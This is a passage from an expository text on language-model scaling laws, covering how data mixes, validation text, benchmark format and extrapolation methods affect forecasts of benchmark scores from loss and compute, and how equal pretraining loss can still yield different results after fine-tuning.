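Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) give some evidence from larger models in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*. They fitted an S-shaped curve from MMLU loss to MMLU accuracy on their own models, which had up to 8 billion parameters. The curve also reliably predicted the accuracy of Llama 3, Qwen 3 and OLMo 2, which other developers had trained on different data, as one would expect if the third link were the same for all recipes.

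The question format has to be the same, though. With the usual MMLU prompt, which asks for a letter, the best model Held and colleagues compared answered 82.0% of questions correctly, but compute explained only 28% of the variation in loss. When models had to continue the question with the text of the answer, compute explained 68% of the variation, but the best accuracy fell to 57.7%. Held and colleagues used a compromise that shows the options and measures the loss on the full text of the right one. The best accuracy was then 81.3%, and compute explained 61% of the variation. Their shared curve describes this format, and a different prompt would probably need its own curve.

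### Two corpora with invented numbers

Suppose one developer trains on web pages only, and another trains on a mixture of web pages and mathematics. They measure pretraining loss on the same held-out web text and test their models on the same mathematics benchmark. All the numbers here are invented. For the web-only recipe, let

downstream loss = 1.2 × (pretraining loss − 1.9) + 1.0

and for the mixed recipe, let

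downstream loss = 1.0 × (pretraining loss − 2.0) + 0.5

The third link, from downstream loss to score, is the same for both recipes. Over the range that matters, let the score in per cent be 90 minus 40 times the downstream loss.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Downstream loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web-only | 2.40 | 1.60 | 26% |
| Mixed, with the same pretraining loss | 2.40 | 0.90 | 54% |
| Mixed, with the same compute as the web-only model | 2.50 | 1.00 | 50% |
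| Web-only, with unlimited compute | 1.90 | 1.00 | 50% |

At equal pretraining loss, the mixed recipe scores more than twice as high as the web-only recipe. At equal compute, it has a worse loss on web text because some of its training was on mathematics, but it still scores 24 points higher. The web-only developer could never overtake it by adding compute, because the web-only recipe would score 50% even at its loss floor.

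If the two developers compared downstream losses instead, they would see no difference between the recipes. A web-only model with a pretraining loss of 2.10 and a mixed model with a pretraining loss of 2.74 both have a downstream loss of 1.24 and score about 40%.

The ranking also depends on the choice of held-out text. On mathematical text, the mixed model would have had the lower pretraining loss, so loss would have ranked the two models correctly.

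### Choosing the mix

Developers choose a model's training data, so they can deliberately change the second link. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) criticises earlier work for relating compute to benchmark performance without accounting for the training data, which can change performance with the same compute. A mixture law addresses this by predicting a model's loss from the share of its training text that comes from each source.

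Li, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, include the size of the model in such a law. They assume that any corpus is made of a few hidden kinds of text, such as factual recall or reasoning, and that a model devotes part of its capacity to each. The loss on one kind falls as a power of the capacity it receives. Training divides the total capacity so as to minimise the average loss, which gives more to the kinds that make up more of the mix. With some simplifying assumptions, solving this allocation problem gives

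L(r, M) = C + Σ K_i / (s_i^α_i × M^β_i)

Here r lists each dataset's share of the mix, M is the model's size, and s_i is the share of hidden kind i in the mix. If textbooks are half of the mix, a fifth of their text is factual recall, and the other datasets contain none, then s_i for factual recall is 0.1. The constants C, K_i, α_i and β_i come from fitting the law to small models.

To motivate the law, Li and colleagues trained models of three sizes on a fixed mix of mathematics and general-knowledge text. On mathematics, the largest model improved on the smallest 2.4 times as much as the medium one did. On knowledge text, the ratio was 4.3. Size therefore helped unequally on the two kinds of text, which is a reason for some caution about the single curve that Du and colleagues found for models of different sizes. This doesn't contradict their result, because Li and colleagues compared models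 after equal numbers of training steps, not at equal loss.

The second part of the method predicts each benchmark score with an S-shaped function of many validation losses. Li and colleagues needed more than 200 validation sets for an accurate fit, and with these they predicted accuracy on 14 benchmarks with low error. Scores across different data mixes therefore seem to be predictable from a detailed profile of losses, whereas a single average would hide the differences that matter. With so many inputs, however, the function is very flexible, so predicting scores for models unlike those used to fit it is a harder test.

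Li and colleagues ran one such test on a model much larger than any used in their fit. All their models were mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The largest model in the fit had 7 billion parameters, with 150 million active at a time, and the test model had 55 billion, with 1.2 billion active. They trained the same test design on mixes of English, Chinese, code, mathematics and knowledge data chosen by five methods. They did this in mid-training, a later stage of pretraining in which developers put the quality of text ahead of quantity.

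| Method of choosing the mix | MMLU | MATH | HumanEval | Weighted average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design by hand, with a search on the full-size model | 57.3% | 32.5% | 35.4% | 49.6% |
| Search on small models, then direct transfer | 56.9% | 33.6% | 45.0% | 51.4% |
| Earlier mixture law without model size | 57.9% | 39.3% | 35.3% | 51.9% |
| Earlier mixture law with model size | 56.6% | 39.9% | 42.1% | 52.6% |
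| Capacity-aware law | 57.7% | 37.2% | 45.1% | 53.2% |

The mix hardly affected MMLU scores, which spanned 1.3 points. Scores spanned 7 points on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and nearly 10 on HumanEval. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so 10 points is about 16 problems, and some of that gap could be chance. The capacity-aware law had the highest average, slightly above the next best. It also had the highest average on benchmarks that Li and colleagues had not used to choose the mix, so the gain is less likely to have come from fitting the data to particular tests.

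The best mix under the law also changed with model size, shifting toward knowledge text and away from mathematics and code as models grew. If developers follow such advice, they will train their small and large models on different mixes, so a loss-to-score curve measured on the small models may not apply to the large ones. Lourie and colleagues likewise expect research on data to need different techniques from their small-scale method.

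### Licensed, filtered and synthetic text

The data mix can also change which subjects a model is good at. Held and colleagues trained 255 models with between 10^18 and 10^20 operations of compute, 85 on each of three corpora. Common Pile contains only permissively licensed text, including academic papers and public legal documents. DCLM Baseline consists of filtered web pages. Nemotron-CC combines web pages with rephrasings that another model wrote.

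They used what they call a relative scaling law, which tracks the ratio of a model's errors on two kinds of text as compute F grows:

G(F) = γ × F^Δβ

The constant γ is the initial gap, and Δβ is the difference between the rates of improvement. If Δβ is negative, the kind of text that started behind improves faster and the gap closes. If it is positive, the gap widens.

On MMLU, models at first had a lower loss on science and mathematics questions than on other subjects. The table shows the gap at the lowest and highest compute.

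| Training corpus | Humanities | Social sciences | Other, including health and business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Pile | 29%, falling to 5% or less | 16%, falling to 5% or less | 19%, falling to 5% or less |
| DCLM Baseline | 21%, falling to 12% | 8%, falling to 2% | 4%, falling to none |
| Nemotron-CC | 21%, falling to 4% | 9%, falling to none | 8%, falling to none |

At a hundred times the compute, most of the gaps had nearly closed, whichever corpus the models were trained on. The humanities, which include law and philosophy, still lagged most on DCLM Baseline, and Held and colleagues suggest that web pages contain little reliable text on those subjects. Results from small models may therefore overstate how much the corpus matters for broad knowledge. But 10^20 operations is only about one five-thousandth of the compute used to train Gopher, and showing that the gaps stay small would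 take much larger runs.

Held and colleagues also measured loss on written English from different countries. On all three corpora, the gap between American and Canadian English narrowed with compute, while the gaps for Nigerian and Sri Lankan English widened by 0.3% to 0.9% for each tenfold increase. The rate of improvement for a country's English correlated with its number of English-speaking internet users, at 0.82 to 0.84 depending on the corpus. The number of users is a rough proxy for how much of a country's writing is in the training text, and the comparison covers only about ten varieties of English. Still, the results suggest that models improve more slowly on text that is rare in the mix, so average loss can keep falling while some kinds of text fall further behind.

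Held and colleagues also found that the effect of extra compute depended on how they added it. Making models larger while keeping the amount of training text fixed shifted the gaps between varieties of English, while training one small model on more text improved all varieties together and left the gaps unchanged. A large model and a small model with the same average loss could therefore differ slightly in how well they predict rarer kinds of English. The differences are a few per cent of the loss, probably too small to show in the plots of Du and colleagues.

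### When a falling loss picks the wrong data

Rubin (2026), in *Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code*, varied less of the corpus. In every run, 70% of the text was the same general Python code. The other 30% was a varying mix of three sources: programming instructions with answers from OpenCodeInstruct; 12 synthetic tasks on skills related to coding, such as executing steps and searching; and 15 standard synthetic puzzles. The runs being compared used the same small model design and training budget. Each model then had the same short fine-tuning on OpenCodeInstruct, and Rubin counted the HumanEval problems it solved in at least one of 20 attempts.

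| Make-up of the variable 30% | HumanEval problems solved in 20 attempts |
|---|---|
| General Python code only (no synthetic text) | 16.5% |
| Synthetic coding-related tasks only | 15.9% |
| 75% synthetic tasks, 25% OpenCodeInstruct | 18.9% |
| Half of each | 20.7% |
| 25% synthetic tasks, 75% OpenCodeInstruct | 22.6% |
| OpenCodeInstruct only | 19.5% |

Changing less than a third of the text raised the number of solved problems from 26 to 37. The synthetic tasks helped as a small part of the mix but did slightly worse than ordinary code when they filled the whole variable share. Some of the gain from OpenCodeInstruct may come from fine-tuning on the same examples again. Rubin also reported each model's best result over ten fine-tuning checkpoints, which somewhat inflates all the figures. The exact best proportion is uncertain, but the comparison supports a mix in which OpenCodeInstruct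 dominates.

Rubin then let an algorithm set the mix during training in three runs. The resulting models solved 2.4 to 11.0 percentage points fewer HumanEval problems than matched models with a fixed mix. The algorithm fitted a curve to the recent losses on each source and took more text from the sources whose loss it predicted would fall fastest, which seems sensible if lower loss means more capability. In these runs it cut OpenCodeInstruct to below 5% of the variable share within the first 5,000 of 60,000 steps, and to between 1.2% and 1.4% by the end.

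The algorithm had picked the synthetic tasks because training on them lowered their loss. Rubin found that adding more training text for a task made its loss fall further for 10 of the 12 coding-related tasks, compared with 4 of the 15 standard puzzles. Yet filling the variable share entirely with the coding-related tasks gave the lowest HumanEval result in the table. In a run twice as long, the algorithm eventually returned to OpenCodeInstruct, but only after step 60,000, the point at which Rubin had compared the other runs.

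## Predicting scores from loss beyond the observed range

Rubin's algorithm picked the wrong data because it relied on lower loss leading to a better score. Forecasters rely on the same link when they estimate what a larger model will be able to do, but they must also apply it to losses no model has yet reached. Loss changes smoothly with scale, so people can often extrapolate it a long way. Scores are harder to extrapolate, because a benchmark can show no progress over a thousandfold increase in compute and then improve quickly over the next tenfold.

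### Why a smooth loss can give an abrupt score

Suppose a benchmark awards a point for a ten-token answer only if all ten tokens are right. A model that gives each correct token probability 0.7 and samples tokens from its predicted probabilities produces the whole answer with probability 0.7^10, or about 3%. A better model that gives each correct token probability 0.9 succeeds with probability 0.9^10, or about 35%. The loss per token is 0.36 nats for the weaker model and 0.11 for the better one, a drop of only 0.25.

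For an answer of n tokens with an average loss of ℓ per token, the chance of an exact match is

exp(−n × ℓ)

With ten tokens, every drop of 0.25 nats multiplies the score by about 12. The drop from 0.61 to 0.36 only takes the score from 0.2% to 3%, which is barely visible on a plot, but the next drop of the same size looks like a sudden leap.

| Probability of each correct token | Loss per token | Score, one-token answers | Score, ten-token answers | Score, 30-token answers |
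|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 50% | 0.1% | under 0.01% |
| 0.6 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.6% | under 0.01% |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 70% | 2.8% | under 0.01% |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 80% | 10.7% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 90% | 34.9% | 4.2% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 95% | 59.9% | 21.5% |

Improvement shows up later on tasks with longer answers, and later still when the test is small. For example, a model with a true success rate of 0.6% would solve about one of HumanEval's 164 problems on average, and more than a third of the time it would solve none.

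The formula assumes that the model samples each token from its predicted probabilities. Many tests instead have the model output its most probable token each time, so a model that gives every correct token probability 0.7 would always answer correctly. On these tests, each question changes from wrong to right at the loss where the correct tokens become the most probable ones. The benchmark score therefore rises gradually if the questions vary widely in difficulty, but it can jump if they are all about equally hard.

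### The dispute over emergent abilities

Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, described tasks on which models score close to chance until they reach a certain size. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in reply that the jump in scores can come from the scoring rule, as in the ten-token example, and that a measure that gives partial credit can show steady improvement instead.

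Later work suggests that the scoring rule explains some of the sudden gains, but probably not all. In their 2025 paper on downstream tasks, Lourie and colleagues summarize the evidence: changing the measure sometimes removes the jump, but some breakthroughs remain "stubbornly emergent", as Zhao and colleagues found in 2025. The threshold that Du and colleagues found on exam questions is another example, because it didn't depend on counting correct answers.

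The same contrast between benchmarks appeared in TII's *NeurIPS 2025 E2LMC*, a competition on evaluating models early in training. HellaSwag gave a smooth signal from early on for models of 0.5, 1 and 3 billion parameters, while MMLU became informative only after the models had trained on enough tokens.

Settling the dispute would solve only part of the forecasting problem. Even if the probability of the correct answer rises smoothly, a forecaster predicting the score must know when that probability becomes high enough to earn marks, and can't learn this from small models that are still guessing.

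### An exponential curve and 46 tasks

Gadre and colleagues (2024) proposed a simple formula for the whole loss-to-score curve. For each task they fit

score = a × exp(c × L) + b

where L is the loss on a chosen validation text, and a, b and c are constants. If c is negative and a is positive, b is the score of a model with a very high loss, and the score climbs away from b faster and faster as the loss falls. The exact-match formula above is a special case, with a = 1, b = 0 and c = −n. With other constants the formula can give scores above 100% at low losses, and it then describes only part of the curve.

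Their evidence came from 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, trained on three corpora for different lengths of time. Models of different sizes with equal loss tended to perform equally well, as Du and colleagues also found. The error averaged over many tasks also followed the formula closely. But an average can follow a formula even when many of the individual tasks don't, because rises on some tasks can cancel falls on others.

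Lourie and colleagues therefore looked at the same 46 tasks one by one. They found that 18 (39%) followed the formula closely, and they sorted the other 28 into five types.

| Type | What happens to the score as the loss falls |
|---|---|
| Inverse | It gets worse |
| Nonmonotonic | It changes direction, for example rising and then falling |
| Noisy | It improves overall, but individual models scatter widely |
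| Trendless | It shows no clear pattern |
| Breakthrough | It follows an S-shaped curve, flat at first and then steep |

These failures are not equally serious for forecasting. An S-shaped curve fits the breakthrough tasks, so loss still determines their scores, but forecasters need scores from models on the steep part of the curve to locate the rise. More questions or repeated runs can reduce noise. Only the inverse and nonmonotonic tasks contradict the idea that lower loss means a better score, at least over the range of these models.

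The 39% figure depends on which tasks and models the study used. The tasks came from well-known collections, including BIG-Bench, a large set of unusual tests, and Lourie and colleagues argue that their choice was not abnormal. But some tasks that showed no trend may have been too hard for models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, and could show a trend in larger ones. The study still establishes that a forecaster has to check each task's curve before extending it.

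### Changing the validation text

Lourie and colleagues also used the data from Gadre and colleagues to test how much the choice of validation text matters. They compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, which contains code and other material as well as web pages. They measured loss on C4 or on 100 Programming Languages, a collection of source code, and plotted it against scores on HellaSwag and CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation.

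| Benchmark | Loss measured on C4 | Loss measured on code |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | The two corpora give the same curve | C4 looks much better |
| CoQA | RedPajama looks better | C4 looks better |

On CoQA, the better corpus changes with the validation text, although the models and their CoQA scores are exactly the same.

This can happen because each model's position on the horizontal axis depends on the validation text. Suppose a C4 model and a RedPajama model both score 60% on HellaSwag, but their losses on code are 3.0 and 1.5 because the RedPajama model has seen more code. On a plot of HellaSwag score against code loss, the C4 model's curve looks better because it reaches the same score at a much higher loss, but this difference only shows that the C4 model predicts code poorly.

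Each corpus gives its own line from pretraining loss to downstream loss, so a developer who compares two corpora by loss can find either one better, depending on the text used to measure the loss. The choice of text matters less for models trained on the same corpus, because changing it moves all the points in a similar way. Loss on text that resembles the benchmark is generally the more sensible choice, but no single text will resemble every benchmark.

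### Two research groups, different trends

One research group's curve may not match another's, even on the same corpus and benchmark. Lourie and colleagues compared the results of Gadre and colleagues with those of Magnusson and colleagues (2025), who also trained on C4 and other web corpora. The two studies shared ten tasks. To put both sets of results on one axis, Lourie and colleagues measured C4 loss for 200 of Magnusson's checkpoints, which had 20 million to 1 billion parameters.

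Three tasks gave clearly different trends:

- On MMLU, scores rose as loss fell in both studies, but the shape of the trend and the amount of noise differed greatly.
- On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, scores changed direction in Gadre's results and followed a clean curve in Magnusson's.
- On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, Magnusson's results showed no trend, while a trend was visible in Gadre's.

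The BoolQ results don't really conflict, because Magnusson's models covered too narrow a range of losses to reveal the trend, as Lourie and colleagues point out. The CommonsenseQA disagreement is more serious, but the two groups used different versions of the task. Gadre's software offered fewer answer choices, which raises the score a model gets by guessing. The groups also used different model architectures, prompts, and numbers of worked examples in the prompts.

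The comparison doesn't show which of these differences changed the trend. Most of them concern the test rather than the model, which suggests that the third link, from downstream loss to score, depends partly on how a group runs its benchmark. Held and colleagues saw the same when changing the question format altered how well compute explained MMLU loss. Mistakes can have a similar effect. An early version of Gadre's software marked the wrong answers as correct on SIQA, a test of social reasoning, so Lourie and colleagues left that task out of their analysis.

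Lourie and colleagues limit their conclusion to current practice and expect that better methods might make such forecasts reliable. Several later papers propose such methods.

### Forecasting scores directly from compute

Most forecasts of benchmark scores use two stages. The forecaster predicts the loss on the benchmark's answers from compute, and then predicts the score from that loss. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, leave out the loss and predict the score from compute C:

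−ln Q = A / C^α

Q is the score as a fraction between 0 and 1, and A and α are constants fitted for each benchmark. On multiple-choice tests, where guessing earns points, Q is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the model achieves. With a chance level of 25%, for example, a score of 40% gives Q = (0.40 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.20.

This smooth law produces an S-shaped curve of scores. For example, with invented constants, if −ln Q is 3 at some amount of compute and α is 0.3, then Q is 5%, and four successive tenfold increases in compute raise it to 22%, 47%, 69% and 83%. The gains are largest in the middle, and the law never predicts a score above 100%. Since some benchmarks contain wrong or ambiguous answers, Krajewski and colleagues also offer a version with a lower ceiling.

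They tested the law in 130 training runs, with models of up to 17 billion parameters trained on up to 350 billion tokens. The training text was 75% web pages, 15% code and 10% mathematical reasoning. They fitted the constants to runs with 20 tokens per parameter and at most 6 × 10^21 operations, then predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. For comparison, they also fitted a more flexible curve with six constants, whose slope can change once.

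| Benchmark | What it tests | Error of the two-constant law (points) | Error of the six-constant curve (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | School science | 1.9 | 5.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | Harder school science | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| SciQ | Science questions | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| PIQA | Everyday physical reasoning | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing the likely next event | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| WinoGrande | What a pronoun refers to | 1.2 | 3.6 |
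| WebQS | Short factual questions | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| TriviaQA | Factual recall | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| LAMBADA | The last word of a passage | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| GSM8K | Mathematical word problems | 5.6 | 8.1 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| LBPP | Programming | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Average | | 2.0 | 2.5 |

These forecasts are good, although neither formula is clearly better, since each is more accurate on six benchmarks. The average error is 2 points, but relative errors are larger on hard tests. On LBPP, where scores were low, an error of 1.5 points was 13% of the score.

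Krajewski and colleagues then compared the direct law with two-stage forecasts on the same models. The direct law's average error was 1.5 points, against 4.4 and 4.7 for two versions of the two-stage method. They attribute the difference to compounding errors, since the second stage magnifies small mistakes in the predicted loss. They say the two-stage versions often fitted the training data better but still extrapolated worse. On average, however, both fitted the data worse than the direct law, explaining 94% and 97% of the variation in scores against its 99%. Part of the problem may therefore be a poor choice of formulas for the second stage.

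In the same experiments, Krajewski and colleagues tested the third link directly by fitting S-shaped curves that predict the score from several loss-like measures, including the average log probability of the correct answer. Each measure explained more than 95% of the variation in score. So within one recipe, downstream loss and score are closely related, and the hard part is predicting both for a larger model.

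Two choices made the forecasts easier. The largest held-out model used only 6.7 times the compute of the largest model in the fit. Krajewski and colleagues also dropped every run that scored less than 5 points above chance, because such scores are noisy. The law therefore applies only once models have started to improve on a benchmark, and it cannot predict when an ability will first appear.

Compute alone predicts the score only if the ratio of tokens to parameters stays fixed. To cover other ratios, Krajewski and colleagues replaced the right-hand side with separate terms for parameters N and tokens D:

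−ln Q = A / N^α + B / D^β

This formula has the same form as the loss law of Hoffmann and colleagues, but without the constant term for the lowest reachable loss. Its average error was 1.8 points on held-out runs, which had either more compute or 160 tokens per parameter. A similar formula for programming tests includes the number of attempts per problem, so a score also depends on the compute used to run the model. It fits a pattern in which extra attempts help more for models trained with more compute.

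Krajewski and colleagues also trained models on C4 alone, with 44 different amounts of compute. A law of the same form fitted well on the eight benchmarks where these models scored more than 10 points above chance. On code and mathematics, the C4 models did no better than guessing, whereas the larger models trained on the mixture scored about 58% on GSM8K, a figure inferred from the ratio between the absolute and relative errors. Using the mixture's constants for a C4 model would therefore give badly wrong predictions of its mathematics scores.

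The law therefore has the same form across corpora, at least for general knowledge, but its constants have to be refitted for each data mix. Krajewski and colleagues say that scaling claims depend on the data mix, and that they did not test other recipes, such as mixtures of experts, or the effect of post-training.

### Delphi's forecasts of loss and scores

A forecast is more convincing if the forecaster publishes it before seeing the result. The Marin Community, a project that trains language models in public, did this in 2026 with Delphi, a set of base models made with a single recipe. The training text combined web pages, code and mathematics. The runs used from 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 operations. The largest model had 25 billion parameters, trained on about 600 billion tokens, and used roughly a fifth of the compute of DeepMind's Gopher.

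The Marin Community fitted a scaling law to the small models and registered a forecast of the largest model's final loss in advance. The forecast was within 0.2% of the actual loss, although the experiments behind it used 300 times less compute than the largest run. This is a strong result for the first link, from compute to pretraining loss, and the Marin Community extrapolated much further than Krajewski and colleagues did.

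Predicting loss accurately took some skill in fitting. *Meta Models* (2026) compares several ways of predicting loss on Paloma, a collection of varied texts, for the seven Delphi runs that used 10^21 operations or more. The Marin Community's earlier forecast had an average error of 0.018 nats. A standard Chinchilla law fitted to the 81 smaller runs had an average error of 0.149 nats, about eight times as much.

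Different sets of constants can fit the data equally well and then diverge beyond it. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) collected the results of four series of training runs, including Delphi, Llama 3 and the runs of Krajewski and colleagues. They fitted the five-constant law of Hoffmann and colleagues with the usual method, then searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well. When they extended each curve to 300 times the compute of the largest run, the compute the curves predicted for reaching the same loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146.

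Mlodozeniec and Frei deliberately chose the most extreme fits, so two ordinary fits would usually disagree less. But the usual method returns only one set of constants and doesn't show that others fit equally well. Delphi's accurate forecast shows that a careful team can extrapolate loss well, though it doesn't guarantee the next extrapolation will work.

A small error in the predicted loss can produce a large error in the predicted score. Suppose a model is predicted to answer correctly 35% of the time on a task with ten-token answers. If its loss on each answer token is 0.018 nats higher than predicted, the true rate is about 29%, and if it is 0.018 lower, the rate is about 42%. If the loss is 0.149 higher, the rate is about 8%.

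The Marin Community also forecast Delphi's scores on MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K. The small models' scores were not useful for this, because below about 10^21 operations they stay near chance even while the probabilities of the correct answers improve. The Marin Community therefore first used compute to predict a smooth measure, which was the log probability of each option for multiple-choice tests and bits per byte for tests with written answers. It then converted this measure to a score with an S-shaped curve fitted to models from outside the Delphi suite.

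The second step assumes that the third link is the same for all recipes. Work by Brandfonbrener and colleagues and by Held and colleagues gives some reason to believe this for multiple-choice questions in a fixed format, but there is less evidence for written answers. A model can solve a problem in different words from the reference solution, so its loss on the reference partly measures how closely the model's style matches the reference's.

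Delphi's model card reports the accuracy of the loss forecast but not of the benchmark forecasts, so the 0.2% figure doesn't measure the accuracy of the full forecast from compute to score. The benchmark forecasts also cover only base models. *Delphi-25B-SimpleRL-Math* describes reinforcement learning that raised the largest model's training reward on hard mathematics from about 4% to 29% without further pretraining.

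### Giving small models hints

When every small model scores near zero on a benchmark, one can make the questions easier until the models start to get some right. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, do this with three kinds of hint, each with an adjustable level H:

- **Truncation:** the model sees the first part of a correct solution.
- **Masking:** the model sees the solution with a share of the words hidden.
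- **Logit mixing:** a stronger model that knows the solution influences the choice of each token.

At H = 0 there is no hint, so the benchmark is the original one. The hinted solutions leave out the final answer so the model cannot copy it.

Accuracy rose smoothly with hint level and model size. On GSM8K without hints, Delphi models trained with fewer than 10^22 operations scored between 0.5% and 2%. With half of the solution's words visible, every model trained with at least 9 × 10^18 operations scored above 7%. Here the hint made progress visible with about a thousandth of the compute.

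van Adrichem and colleagues describe accuracy with a single formula:

score = max(F, B + (A − B) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

Here σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, C is the logarithm of the model's compute or number of parameters, and A and B are the upper and lower limits of the curve. F is the floor score of weak models. The other constants set the curve's position and slope. A hint is equivalent to extra scale in this formula, since raising H by one unit has the same effect as raising C by β₂/β₁. The researchers fit the formula to small models' scores at all hint levels, then set H to 0 to predict a large model's score on the original benchmark.

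They tested this on Delphi and on four families of post-trained models (Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Qwen3.5 and Gemma-3). The benchmarks were GSM8K, AIME (an American mathematics competition) and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert-written questions. The median error in forecasting the largest model's score was 4.3 percentage points, compared with 21 points for an ordinary S-shaped curve fitted to the same models' scores without hints.

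The ordinary curve can fail badly when it is fitted only to near-zero scores. Fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, it predicted an AIME score close to 100% for the 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 12%. The hinted forecast from the same two models was off by 3 points.

On Delphi, logit mixing worked best. Using only models trained with up to 10^20 operations, it predicted the GSM8K score of the 10^23 model to within 3 points of the true 25.9%. The ordinary curve, which used no hints, was 13 points too low, and it was still 12 points too low when its data included models trained with up to 10^22 operations. The logit-mixing result is the best evidence so far that a sudden rise in a score can be forecast from models trained with far less compute.

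The hinted forecast needed more than one run for most amounts of compute. With a single run at each, its average error across choices of training models rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. Small models with the same recipe and compute can evidently differ enough by chance to make a long extrapolation unreliable. The true score is also somewhat uncertain, because the Marin Community trained the 10^23 model only once.

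The comparison also favoured hints because the main results exclude pairs of model family and benchmark in which every model already scored above zero. Those are the cases where an ordinary curve has its best chance of forecasting well. The hinted method was closer for the largest model in 17 of the 19 forecasts shown. This is good evidence that hints help when small models score near zero, but weaker evidence about how much they help in general.

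Delphi is the only one of the five families built as a series for scaling experiments, with one data recipe throughout. Van Adrichem and colleagues say they therefore can't tell how much of the error on the other families comes from their method and how much from differences between the models. They also fit the constants separately for each family, so their accurate forecast for Delphi can't be used to predict the GSM8K score of a model trained on a different data mix. To predict that, someone would have to train and test a new series of small models.

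In another experiment, van Adrichem and colleagues compared models from different families, choosing seven with nearly equal AIME scores, from 0.06% to 0.81%, and another seven with scores of 1.7% to 3.0% on Humanity's Last Exam. They determined the true order using 4,096 attempts per problem on AIME and 1,024 on Humanity's Last Exam. They then ranked the models by their loss on correct solutions and compared the two orders with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for a random order. Kendall's τ was 0.33 on AIME and −0.05 on Humanity's Last Exam.

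Loss on the solutions was therefore a poor guide to which of these weak models was slightly better. The differences were tiny, so loss might still separate a weak model from a strong one. Claude and GPT models wrote the solutions, so a model trained on similar writing may predict them well without being better at solving the problems.

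## Equal loss, different results after fine-tuning

The fourth link is post-training, which usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, or further training on a much smaller set of example requests and good answers. Learning rates, schedules and weight decay hardly moved the lines that Mayilvahanan and colleagues drew for base models, but they matter more after fine-tuning. Two base models with the same loss can score differently after the same fine-tuning.

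### Models at the lowest possible loss

Nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach on real text. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) generated artificial text from known rules so that they could calculate the minimum loss. For one dataset, generated from a random grammar, it was 3.196 nats. The models filled in a hidden word from the words on both sides of it, instead of predicting the next word. A model that reaches the minimum predicts exactly the true probabilities, so loss can't be used to tell such models apart.

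Liu and colleagues then froze each model and trained a simple classifier on its internal activations, a method called linear probing. In tasks A and B below, the classifier had to identify grammatical categories at different positions in the sentence.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training designed to spoil later use | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
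| Lookup table of the true probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The first two models have the same design and 235 million parameters. The lookup table is a hypothetical model whose only internal activations are the correct probabilities. It has the best loss but the worst results, so the classifier must be using something in the trained networks that isn't in their predictions.

Larger models also did better at the same loss. Scaling up raised probing accuracy by 6.9 points on the grammar data, and by 4.5 and 2.0 points on two other artificial datasets. This seems to conflict with the single curve that Du and colleagues found for models of different sizes. But they scored the models' own answers, and their models were trained on real text, where the loss could still fall. Liu and colleagues say that the effect is most prominent near the lowest possible loss, which was impractical for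 them to reach on real data. Their experiment proves that models with equal loss can differ, but it doesn't measure how large the difference would be between two models that a developer might train.

### More pretraining, worse fine-tuned models

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found a case of this in a real model, OLMo-1B. This open model has about a billion parameters and was pretrained on 3 trillion tokens, and its developers published checkpoints from throughout pretraining. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned a series of these checkpoints on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of conversations with an assistant. For each checkpoint, they picked the learning rate that gave the best instruction following.

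The base model's scores rose throughout pretraining. But after fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token model did up to 3% worse than the 2.3-trillion-token one on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and about 2% worse on ARC's science questions. Its results fell to the level of a model pretrained on half as many tokens, 1.5 trillion. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. In OLMo-1B, it appeared beyond about 2.5 trillion tokens with two instruction datasets.

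The damage from extra pretraining varied by test. After the checkpoints were fine-tuned to take images as input, scores on image tasks kept improving with more pretraining, but scores on PIQA, a text benchmark, got worse.

All the OLMo-1B checkpoints came from one run with a falling learning rate, a weakness they share with the checkpoints of Du and colleagues. Springer and colleagues therefore trained small models of 15 to 90 million parameters from scratch on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run. They then added random noise to the parameters. The same amount of noise raised loss on ordinary web text more in models that had trained for longer. At first the base model improved faster than this sensitivity grew, so the loss after adding noise still fell with more pretraining, but past a certain number of tokens it began to rise.

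Fine-tuning the small models at a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern on mathematics, code and question answering. The noise experiment is more informative than the fine-tuning one because a model learns nothing from noise, so whatever made the longer-trained models fragile was already present before fine-tuning.

### Sharpness

One can picture the pretraining loss as the height of a landscape, with a position for every possible setting of the parameters. Pretraining ends near the bottom of a valley. Sharpness is the curvature of the loss around that point, meaning how steeply the valley walls rise. Fine-tuning moves the parameters some distance away, towards a setting that suits the new examples. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, use a standard approximation to estimate what this does to the original loss:

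new loss ≈ old loss + slope × distance + ½ × curvature × distance²

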